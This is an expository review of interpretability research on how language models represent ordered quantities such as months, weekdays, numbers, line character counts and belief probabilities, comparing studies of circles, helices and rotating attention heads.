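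A rotation and an ordinary sum give the same final answer. If the months are spaced 30° apart on a ring, with January at 30°, then August is at 240°. Adding six months rotates it by 180° to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of February. The model could instead add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. The methods differ in their intermediate result, because sums of 2 and 14 share a position on the ring but remain distinct in ordinary addition.

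The model's accuracy gives a first hint.

| Questions | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up to one full cycle | 82% | 92% | 97% |
| Adding up to two full cycles | 65% | 71% | 71% |
| Sum does not pass the end of the cycle | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Sum passes the end of the cycle | 55% | 65% | 61% |

A rotation should work equally well everywhere on a ring, so Feucht and colleagues take the drop after December as a sign that the months still have a beginning and an end. But this evidence depends on the prompt. In the month questions of Engels and colleagues, 78 of the 144 sums pass December, and the closely related Llama 3 8B got 77 of those right. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B imply about 52 out of 78 on the same range of sums.

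The interventions are more convincing. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains the matrix R so that copying its subspace produces the predicted answer. They ran the search separately for each task, at the last token before the answer. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy on held-out prompt pairs, just before and just after the MLP block of layer 18.

| Copied information | Months | Weekdays | Hours | Addition |
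|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value, before the block | 93% | 99% | 94% | 62% |
| Amount to add, before the block | 98% | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Answer, after the block | 85% | 98% | 94% | 97% |

Copying the starting month is about 80 percentage points less accurate after the block, so the block seems to combine the two inputs. High scores alone would be weaker evidence than they look, because the training searched for subspaces that work, and with only 98 weekday questions, the test pairs must reuse questions from training.

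Copying between tasks is a harder test because the subspaces for months and addition came from separate searches. When the researchers copied the result of "6+8=" into a month question, they expected the model to answer February. For months, weekdays and hours, the model gave the expected answer in at least 40% of cases. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model output 14. Across the month questions, it gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never output a month.

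Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but after copying they produced different numbers. A position on the month ring could not distinguish them. The model often computed the sum correctly even when it gave the wrong month. When it got questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, copying revealed the correct sum of 30 in 63% of cases. The error in those cases must come from converting the sum into a month, a step that Feucht and colleagues did not analyse.

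The weekday results are less tidy. The copied sums were four higher than they would be if Monday were 1, so the model seems to treat Monday as 5. A separate steering experiment worked best when Saturday was treated as 0. The two numberings can be reconciled because Saturday is 10 if Monday is 5, and the steering changed only components that are the same for 0 and 10. Feucht and colleagues don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

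### Twenty-eight neurons

Much of the addition at layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the MLP block. Feucht and colleagues chose neurons whose outputs lie largely in the subspace for the answer to ordinary sums. The same criterion selects 16 of these neurons for months and 15 for weekdays. For hours, it selects 25 of them and one other neuron.

| Accuracy | Weekdays | Months | Hours | Addition |
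|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 92% | 81% | 93% | 95% |
| Only the 28 neurons active in the block | 90% | 78% | 81% | 86% |
| The 28 neurons set to zero | 41% | 37% | 51% | 24% |

The neurons fall into groups that respond periodically to the sum, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group calculates only the remainder after dividing the sum by its period. For 18 + 4 = 22, the groups with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 represent remainders of 0, 2, 2 and 2. Zeroing only the two period-2 neurons moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

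None of these periods is 7, 12 or 24. To test the periodic components, Feucht and colleagues found them in ordinary sums and then changed them in the calendar questions. The answers generally changed to the intended day, month or hour, but only when the researchers made the components ten times their normal size, and the intervention largely failed on some prompts. Other parts of the activation probably also carry the sum.

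### Where the two papers conflict

The disagreement is about the last token before the answer. Engels and colleagues removed the parts of Mistral's layer 25 activations at that token that were explained by the starting day and the number of days, and found that the rest formed a clear circle of answers. They suggested that the model might produce this circle with the "clock" algorithm, which adds angles, or the related "pizza" algorithm, both of which had been found in small networks trained on modular addition. Feucht and colleagues conclude that Llama-3.1-8B does not calculate on such a circle, because the sum appears at layer 18 and they could not reliably find a circle of days, months or hours at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

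| Place | Engels and colleagues | Feucht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The day or month named in the question | A circle, and changing it changes the answer | A circle at most layers |
| Last token, where the inputs combine | Perhaps a clock or pizza algorithm | Ordinary addition at layer 18 |
| Last token, later layers | A circle of answers | A circle of answers from layers 22 to 25 |

Only the middle row contains a conflict. The ring at the input can represent August, which the model then converts to 8 before adding. The late circle can represent February after the model converts the sum, 14, back to a month. This order also fits Engels and colleagues' finding that the answer in Llama 3 8B forms around layers 20 to 25.

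Failing to find a circle at layer 18 is not strong evidence by itself. Feucht and colleagues searched only the first five principal components, and Engels and colleagues had reported that the answer circle did not appear in the main components until they removed the interference caused by the inputs. The search could therefore have missed a small circle. The separate results for 3 and 15 are better evidence because they show what the model had calculated.

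The conflict may also come from a difference between models. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B, and neither paper reports copying sums between tasks in Mistral 7B.

Ordinary addition still supports the verdict that the months are one feature with ordered values, because the model has to use their order to turn August into 8 and 14 into February, even if it never rotates anything. Wurgaft and colleagues applied their smooth steering after this addition, so it changed how the model represented its answer, not the calculation that produced it.

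### Numbers on a helix

If calendar questions depend on numbers, the same problem arises for the numbers themselves. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied whole numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They model the activation for a number a as

h = C B(a)ᵀ

where B(a) contains a itself and, for each period T of 2, 5, 10 and 100, the pair cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T). The matrix C converts these nine values into an activation. With one period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, a curve that goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line. With four periods, it goes round four circles at different speeds while moving along one line.

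When the researchers broke GPT-J's activations into waves, the periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out. They also included a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10. The method is somewhat fragile, since the wave with period 2 was prominent for the 360 numbers from 0 to 359 but not when they added one more number. However, later interventions supported a role for period 2.

To test the formula, they replaced the activation for a number in GPT-J with a fitted one and measured how much this raised the score of the corresponding answer. Addition gave these results:

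| Replacement | Increase in the answer's score |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the linear term | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

Most of the helix's causal effect comes from its circles. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no causal effect, so the formula isn't simply flexible enough to fit anything. The weekday experiment on circles had no such control. The helix did worse than principal components for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, which suggests that the activations contain structure the helix misses.

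Adding with the line alone would be inaccurate. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's numbers with an R² of 0.997, but numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of 28.9, so the remaining error is still about 28.9 × √0.003 = 1.6. Adding two positions and comparing the total with a third combines three such errors, for a typical error of 2.7. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the result is within half a unit of the right answer only about 15% of the time. The researchers measured less than 20%, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

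The circles add precision that the line lacks. A position on the line might narrow a number to between 17 and 21, and the circle with period 10 can then identify its last digit as 9, which gives 19. The method fails when the last digit is right but the rough position is wrong. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add by combining angles, as in the clock algorithm. They could not isolate the step that combines the angles, and their account of the last token fits Llama-3.1-8B less well than the other two models. Feucht and colleagues later found neurons in Llama that show more directly, though still incompletely, how it adds.

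### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose a different arrangement, with a separate circle for each digit. For numbers up to 2,000, they trained linear maps to place each digit on its own circle with ten positions. The maps recovered all the digits of unseen numbers with an average accuracy of 91% in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Maps that used a single circle for the whole value recovered the number less than 1% of the time.

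Levy and Geva then tried to change one digit of a number in Llama 3 8B by moving it to the opposite side of its circle. Changing the tens digit of 375 this way should give 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for hundreds, 10% for tens and 15% for units, and came close in about half. An intervention on a linear representation of value was exact in less than 1% of cases. The digit circles therefore affect the output, but the low rate of exact changes means the model may also use other representations. They allow for several redundant ones.

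The model's mistakes also suggest that it handles digits separately. When it added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit. When it had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, it was right 94% of the time if they differed in the units and 92% if they differed in the hundreds. If it compared positions on a line, it should be much more accurate when the numbers differ by at least 100 than when they differ by less than 10.

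The two accounts are equivalent for the last digit, because a circle with period 10 is the same as a circle for the units digit. They differ for the tens digit. On a circle for the tens digit, 10 to 19 share one point and 20 to 29 share the next, 36° further on. On the circle with period 100, each number is 3.6° further on than the one before, so the position changes gradually instead of in steps.

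Accurate digit recovery can't settle this. Suppose the model has only the gradual circle, and a linear map turns it back by 4.5 numbers. Then 19 moves to 14.5 and 20 moves to 15.5. In units of ten, these are 1.45 and 1.55, which round to 1 and 2. The same rule gives the correct tens digit for every number from 0 to 99. A researcher could instead check which numbers produce mistakes. With a gradual circle, errors in the tens digit should be most common for numbers ending in 9 or 0, which lie closest to the rounding boundaries.

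### The neighbours of 19

The number 19 belongs with 20 or with 29, depending on which component a researcher measures. In the table, which uses an invented scale, every circle has a radius of 1 and consecutive numbers are 0.1 apart on the line. The last column shows how single linkage with a threshold of 0.5 groups the numbers from 0 to 99.

| Component | From 19 to 20 | From 19 to 29 | Groups |
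|---|---|---|---|
| Linear term | 0.10 | 1.00 | one row, from 0 to 99 |
| Period 100 | 0.06 | 0.62 | one loop, with 99 next to 0 |
| Period 10 | 0.62 | 0 | ten groups, one for each last digit |
| Period 5 | 1.18 | 0 | five groups, such as 4, 9, 14, 19 |
| Period 2 | 2.00 | 0 | odd and even |

With all the components together and circles of equal size, 19 is 2.40 from 20 and only 1.18 from 29. The circles in a real model need not be equal, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that their size in GPT-J roughly increases with the period. If the radii are 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 for periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 (also invented), the same formula puts 19 at 1.00 from 20 and 1.59 from 29, so 20 is now closer.

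A chain through last digits would group 9, 19 and 29. This chain is correct for the variable "last digit", but false if the researcher calls the numbers similar quantities. Similarly, the loop with period 100 would misrepresent size because it puts 99 beside 0. The linear term keeps those two apart.

### One feature, several, or both

Modell and colleagues define a feature by its set of values, and by that definition number can be one feature, because all nine terms of the helix depend on the same variable, a. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with period 100 to GPT-J, leaving out numbers that end in 3, and then checked where 3, 13 and so on up to 93 would land. Each landed roughly where expected, with 93 between 89 and 95. However, the single feature may not extend far, because GPT-J's main component jumps at 100, as if three-digit numbers lay in a separate region.

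The evidence for several superposed features is that researchers can change or remove some parts separately. Levy and Geva sometimes changed one digit without changing the others. Feucht and colleagues found groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that write to separate sets of directions, one for each period. Removing the two parity neurons mainly blurs the distinction between odd and even. Feucht and colleagues also cite *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of how different language models learn similar number representations, as a source for the same kind of base-10 periods.

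The separability test of Engels and colleagues can classify numbers as one feature or two, depending on the shape of the tens component. If a sample covers the numbers from 0 to 99 evenly, separate circles for the tens and the units count as two features, like the decade and last digit of a year. On an exact helix, the whole number, including its last digit, can be read from the linear term, so this split fails. If the line and the circle with period 100 have errors of several units, they carry very little information about the last digit, and the representation is nearly separable again.

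"Number" is therefore one feature if "feature" means a variable whose values the model distinguishes and orders, but several if it means a part of the activation that varies or acts independently. Both definitions are defensible. The first is enough to explain how a model can treat August as 8 in a sum, while the second is more useful for predicting GPT-J's errors of 10.

Neither reading shows that the model represents number continuously, because all these experiments used whole numbers. A decimal, such as the 17.3 in the temperature example, would be a better test. On the period-10 circle, 17 is at 252° and 18 is at 288°, so a continuous helix should place 17.3 at 262.8°. If the model stores 17 and the digit 3 as separate values, the period-10 angle should stay at 252°, with the 3 represented elsewhere.

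## Character counts and text positions

The weekdays, months and numbers in these experiments all appear in the text as words or numerals, so a model might represent neighbouring values separately only because their tokens differ. The number of characters since the last line break avoids this problem because it isn't written in the text, and a model has to estimate it from the lengths of the tokens since the break. This character count is also the best-supported case of a chain that is one gradual feature.

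The character count matters in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and court rulings. In October 2025, Anthropic published *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which studies how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in such text. In one prompt, lines are limited to 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. Counting the space before it, "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters and fit, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line.

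### A curve in six dimensions

The team took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages. The averages form a curve like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the other three.

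They first noticed the count in a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that works on several layers at once. Ten of its 10 million features together cover the curve, and for most counts two are active. Just before "aluminum", for example, one active feature responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and another to counts of about 45 to 65. These ranges get wider as the count grows. Activations rebuilt from the ten features alone follow nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

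Crosscoders of different sizes divided this curve in nearly the same places, whereas SAEs trained on a circle can divide it anywhere. The team suggest that the start of the line fixes one end of the curve and so anchors the first feature. Some features did split further. Three of them cover roughly the same counts but respond differently depending on the line width, so the model may not represent the count entirely separately from the width.

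Two interventions show that the model uses these six dimensions. Setting the activation to zero in these dimensions made predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed them elsewhere. In the "aluminum" prompt, the team also subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count, in three early layers and at the last two tokens. Making this change only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

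### Why the count does not lie on a straight line

A linear formula can recover the count from Haiku's activations with an R² of 0.985. The counts could lie along a line or along a curve that advances steadily in one direction, since either would give this result. If the counts from 1 to 150 are equally common, their standard deviation is 43.3, so this R² still leaves a typical error of 43.3 × √0.015 = 5.3 characters.

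A straight line is too short to keep 150 character counts well separated. If every activation must stay within a distance of 1 from a common centre, the line can be at most 2 long, so neighbouring counts spaced evenly along it are only 2 / 149 ≈ 0.013 apart. Making the line longer would not help much, because the model's normalisation step removes most differences in the activations' lengths.

At the other extreme, the model could give every count its own dimension. Any two counts would then be 1.41 apart, far enough to distinguish easily even with noise. But this would use 150 dimensions for one quantity, and 41 would be no more similar to 42 than to 150.

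A curve that bends through a few dimensions is a compromise. For an invented example, take three circles of equal size in six dimensions, and let the count go round them once every 400, 133.3 and 80 characters. If the whole vector has length 1, the cosine between two counts that are *d* characters apart is

⅓ [ cos(0.9° × d) + cos(2.7° × d) + cos(4.5° × d) ]

| Characters apart | Cosine on the curve | Distance on the curve | Distance on the straight line |
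|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 50 | −0.24 | 1.57 | 0.67 |
| 83 | 0.17 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| 117 | −0.17 | 1.53 | 1.57 |
| 149 | 0.23 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

Neighbouring counts are four times as far apart as they are on the line, and similarity still falls gradually as the gap between counts grows to 50 characters. The drawback is that distant counts are no longer in order. Counts 83 characters apart are more alike than counts 50 characters apart.

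Haiku's activations have the same ripples. As two character counts move apart, the similarity between their activations drops below zero, becomes positive again and then fades. The ripples appear because a narrow peak of similarity requires many high-frequency waves, and a small number of dimensions can represent only some of them. Without the rest, the sum of the waves overshoots zero on either side of the peak.

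The ripples can arise even if the count isn't periodic. The team simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted the six points on each side of it in the sequence and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve, although nothing in the simulation favoured waves.

The ripples limit how low the threshold for grouping activations can go. Ten directions spread evenly along the invented curve would be about 17 characters apart, with a cosine of about 0.63 between neighbours. A threshold of 0.5 would link them in a single row. A threshold of 0.15 would still give one group, but it would also link counts 83 characters apart, so the links would no longer show the order of the counts.

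### Rotating one curve against another

Predicting a line break depends on how much space is left in the line. Haiku represents the width of the previous line on a second curve, in the activation at each line break. Attention heads compare this width with the number of characters so far in the current line. These heads are the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head multiplies the current activation by one matrix and each earlier activation by another. The dot product of the two results determines how much the head draws on that earlier token.

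The team found attention heads whose matrices rotate the count curve relative to the width curve. Before the rotation, a count of 42 best matches a width of 42, and the cosine between count and width directions is at most about 0.25. After the rotation, a count of 42 best matches a slightly larger width, with a cosine close to 1. These heads therefore respond most strongly when the line is almost full.

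In the invented example, rotating each circle by the angle for 11 characters moves every count forward by 11. The response then peaks when 11 characters remain, whether the line is 50 or 100 characters wide. If counts and widths were represented along a straight line instead, their product would not peak at any fixed distance from the end. A count of 42 and a width of 50 give 2,100 with 8 characters left, while a count of 60 and a width of 100 give 6,000 with 40 left.

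One head is not enough to determine the number of remaining characters, because it responds similarly on either side of its peak. The paper gives the example of a head that can't separate 5 remaining characters from 17. In the invented example, a head that peaks at 11 has a cosine of 0.95 in both cases. A second head that peaks at 20 has a cosine of 0.71 with 5 characters left and 0.99 with 17, so the two heads together can distinguish the cases. Haiku uses several such heads and represents the number of remaining characters on another curve, with 92% of the curve's variance in two dimensions.

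In its late layers, the model represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary derived from average activations predicted line breaks with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91.

The researchers also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in records of code changes they can attend to the symbols "@@" instead. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the line-break prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly strings found in code.

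The evidence that Haiku calculates with positions on a curve is much stronger than the evidence that Llama-3.1-8B does so with months. Llama seems to turn the month into an ordinary number before adding. In Haiku, the rotation is part of the calculation, and the researchers found it in the weights.

### What "continuous" means for a whole number

The number of characters in a line is always a whole number, unlike a continuous quantity such as temperature, but the model's estimate of it could easily fall between two whole numbers. The first-layer heads make a rough estimate from the number of tokens since the line break, at about four characters per token, and then adjust it for long and short tokens, rather than counting characters one at a time. The summed outputs of five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

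Activations for neighbouring counts also overlap heavily. The team trained a classifier to choose among the 150 counts, and its root-mean-square error was 5 characters. If we treat this error as normally distributed scatter along the curve, we can calculate how many activations for one count lie past the halfway point to another.

| Characters apart | Activations past the halfway point |
|---|---|
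| 1 | 46% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 20 | 2.3% |
| 30 | 0.1% |

The corresponding figure for neighbouring weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.3% after centring. So an activation for 41 characters is almost as likely to look like one for 42 as one for 41, while centred activations for Monday and Tuesday are hardly ever confused.

This overlap leaves no visible gaps between counts, but the gaps between weekdays also looked full before centring, and the classifier's error includes any effect of the surrounding text. A researcher could check by replacing a name early in a line with names that are one letter longer each time and keeping the rest of the line the same. If the activation at the end of the line moves forward slightly with each added letter, the gradual change is real. If it stays still for several letters and then jumps, the model has separate states that are hidden in the pooled data.

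Even perfect evidence from this test would not settle what a character count of 41.5 means, but this matters little when the error is 5 characters. Between counts ten or more characters apart, intermediate values occur constantly in ordinary text, and the model treats them as intermediate when it estimates the remaining space. It is therefore reasonable to describe the representation as continuous down to a resolution of about five characters.

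### Tests passed and tests missing

| Test | The character count in Haiku |
|---|---|
| A scale that doesn't come from the activations | Passed, since anyone can count the characters |
| Order and graded similarity | Passed at short range, with ripples at long range |
| Dictionary features that cover the curve | Passed, with ten overlapping features |
| Changing the value changes the output | Passed, using the average activations for whole counts |
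| The model calculates with the position | Passed, with rotation in attention heads |
| Finding the group without labels | No published result |
| Predicting counts left out when drawing the curve | No published result |
| Matched contexts | No published result |
| Sensitivity between values | No published result |

Most of the missing tests are ones that would distinguish a continuous feature from ordered discrete values. The team selected the ten features by sorting tokens by their known count, so they didn't have to decide which features belonged together. They also used all 150 averages to draw the curve. The rebuilt curve is the closest to a test on held-out values, because ten directions reproduce 150 averages by blending neighbouring features. But the crosscoder's training text included all of those counts.

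A sensitivity test would also help with the weekdays, because their sharp steps have not yet been compared with a gradual quantity. Llama-3.1-8B also has a curve for character count, so the count and temperature could both serve as that comparison.

### The same curve in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku's activations, so replications have used models with public weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several model families on web text wrapped at 150 characters. Accuracy below is the share of expected line breaks that a model predicted, and R² measures how well a linear formula recovers the character count.

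| Model | Accuracy | Best R² (layer) | Variance of the averages in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 (6) | 79% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 (3) | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 (6) | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 (5) | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 (11) | 94% |

The curve therefore occurs in models other than Haiku. It isn't enough for breaking lines, since the two Pythia models represent the count about equally well but differ greatly in accuracy. Model size doesn't explain the differences. The largest GPT-2 model has more parameters than Pythia-410m but predicts far fewer line breaks. T-Tech attributes this difference to the training text.

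Much of the apparent rotation of the "helix" could be the ordinary bending of a row. In their measurements of Llama-3.1-8B, the curve turned by an average of 1.94° per character in the plane of the first two components, or about 289° over the whole range. The row of seven items that formed a horseshoe in the earlier example turned by about 260°. The fitted period for the stronger models was about 155 characters, close to the line width that T-Tech had chosen. Wrapping the text at 100 characters would show whether the period comes from the model or from the sample text's line width.

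Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, added interventions in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 5, three components accounted for 96.8% of the variance among the averages. Removing those three components greatly increased the model's errors in placing line breaks, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

A helix fitted to individual tokens explained 69% of the variance within the three dimensions used for the fit. Individual activations are much more scattered around the curve than the averages are. A linear formula for the count had an R² of 0.86 over counts from 20 to 150, which corresponds to an error of about 14 characters if those counts are equally common.

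Next, they trained the model to move its average activations onto a perfect helix, without training it on the correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. Most of the improvement from helix training seems to have come from changes to other parts of the activations, because copying only the helix part from the trained model into the original reduced the error just to 12.9. The three dimensions contain information that the model needs, but they aren't its whole representation of the count.

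Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* gives some evidence about how the curve develops. It describes a much smaller transformer trained to break synthetic text at one fixed width. The count curve emerged at about the same time as accurate predictions. Removing the subspace for the count made no difference early in training, but did more and more damage as the curve took shape. We would expect this if the model relies on the curve, although a single fixed width is an easier problem than Haiku's.

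These replications cover only the count curve, so Haiku is still the only model here for which there is direct evidence of heads that rotate the curve.

### Brackets, indentation, tables and magnitudes

Other ordered quantities give less tidy results. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They averaged the activations for each value and counted how many principal components accounted for 90% of the variance. They also fitted a formula to predict the value from single activations.

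| Quantity | Values | Components needed | Best test score, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table column | 0–8 | 1 | 98–100% correct |
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Indentation of Python code | 0–5 | 2–3 | 94–95% correct |
| Table row | 0–14 | 1–4 | 75–82% correct |
| Magnitude of a number | 0–8 | 4–5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 |

Bracket depth shows why a single component isn't enough to identify a one-dimensional curve, although they interpret it as one. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, and depth 0 lies in a different direction. If ten averages coincided and one lay elsewhere, a single component would hold all of the variance. That component would represent only whether the text is inside brackets, and there would be no chain of depths. The recovery formula was right on at least 99% of its training examples but little more than half of the new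 ones.

Bassi and Tomar propose that clean curves appear when a token's identity is enough to determine the value, and give brackets and table columns as examples, but this explanation seems doubtful. In "((", the same token appears at depths 1 and 2, so its identity can't determine the depth. They found the bracket arrangement even before the first layer, where identical tokens have identical activations in these models, so any difference between the average activations for each depth must come from different mixtures of tokens. The character count is also a counterexample, because it depends on every token since the line break but still lies on a clean curve.

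Magnitude is the clearest failure, as the averages show no clear order and none of the 20 SAE features that varied most with magnitude rose or fell steadily with it, in either Gemma model. However, the labels only grouped numbers by powers of ten, so 100 and 999 had the same label while 999 and 1,000 had different ones. Averaging hundreds of different numbers would cancel out any circles for their digits, so the result is compatible with the number helix in GPT-J. It still shows that a quantity can be easy to recover from activations without its averages forming a recognisable curve.

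In one experiment, replacing the three main directions with those from another value made the recovery formula much less accurate, while replacing random directions usually had almost no effect. Bassi and Tomar describe this as causal confirmation in their conference abstract, but in the full paper they say only that the directions contain the information. The study did not test behaviour, so it is still not known whether the model uses these directions to close a bracket or indent a line.

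The Anthropic team found that Haiku does represent table rows and columns on rippled curves like the one for characters, so the differences may depend on the model as well as the quantity. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) examined several ordered sets in a pretrained language model and found that words can form a scale too. Adjectives of size gave the tightest order, running from words for small things to "enormous" and "gigantic".

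### GPT-2's position vectors

Researchers had seen a rippled helix in a language model before any of these studies. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 token positions, and it adds the matching vector to every token before the first layer. In 2023 Adam Yedidia published an online post, *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* cites his work as one of the earliest observations of the ripples in similarity and the helical shape.

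Position enters GPT-2's first layer as a feature with ordered discrete values, even though its vectors lie on a smooth helix. The input at each token contains exactly one of 1,024 fixed position vectors. The vector for position 41 is always the same, and there is none for position 41.5. Later layers could still combine positions into an estimate that varies gradually, as Haiku does with token lengths.

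A helix for token positions doesn't give a model a character count, because tokens differ in length. Of the models discussed here, GPT-2 has the clearest position vectors but the weakest representation of how many characters have passed since the last line break.

### Colour, temperature and belief

Colour and temperature vary continuously outside the model, so they should be better candidates for a continuous feature than a count, but researchers have measured much less about them so far. Bhalla and colleagues plotted activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found smooth arrangements for both. The colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, where hue changes around the bowl and lightness is another dimension. A chain of similar colours can therefore cross the surface by many routes, and we can't tell from its order alone which property is changing.

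They also steered between the average activations for different values. The model's outputs changed smoothly when it had to name the colour for a hex code (a six-character web colour code) or describe a temperature in words. The change shows that the positions affect the output, but its smoothness could just be a blend of the outputs for the two endpoints.

Hex codes would allow a much finer test. The code for red is FF0000 and the code for yellow is FFFF00, with 254 codes between them that differ only in the amount of green. A researcher could draw a curve through the activations for every sixteenth code and check where the others fall. The step from FF7F00 to FF8000 changes the colour no more than the step from FF7E00 to FF7F00, but it changes two characters instead of one. If the activation moves by the same amount in both steps, it follows the colour. A jump at the step to FF8000 would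 suggest that it follows the written characters. The same comparison works for temperatures, with 19.8, 19.9 and 20.0 degrees.

A model's degree of belief is continuous in another sense, because a probability can take any value from 0 to 1. Suppose a text records the tosses of one of two coins. Coin A gives heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%, and both are equally likely at the start. The probability of coin A is 0.8 after one head, 0.94 after two heads, and back to 0.5 after a head and a tail. A good predictor of the next toss has to keep track of this probability, although it never appears in the text.

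Bassi and Tomar cite Adam Shai and colleagues' *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (2024) for the finding that transformers represent such beliefs, sometimes in a fractal pattern. In the coin example, a complicated pattern can arise if there is a 10% chance that someone secretly swaps the coins between tosses, because the order of the results then matters. The probability that the current coin is A is 0.42 after a head then a tail, but 0.58 after a tail then a head. Longer sequences produce many more values, though some ranges may still be empty.

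Steering also provides some evidence. Todd and colleagues cite Sarfati and colleagues (2026) as showing that moving activations along curved representations predictably changes a model's behaviour. For beliefs, a smooth blend of outputs is the correct result, not a possible artefact. Someone who gives coin A a probability of 0.65 should predict heads with a probability of 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.59, a weighted average of the predictions for the two coins.

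Gaps between activations are harder to interpret for beliefs than for weekdays. In the version without swaps, no sequence of tosses gives a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, so no activations should fall in that range even if the model could represent every value in it.
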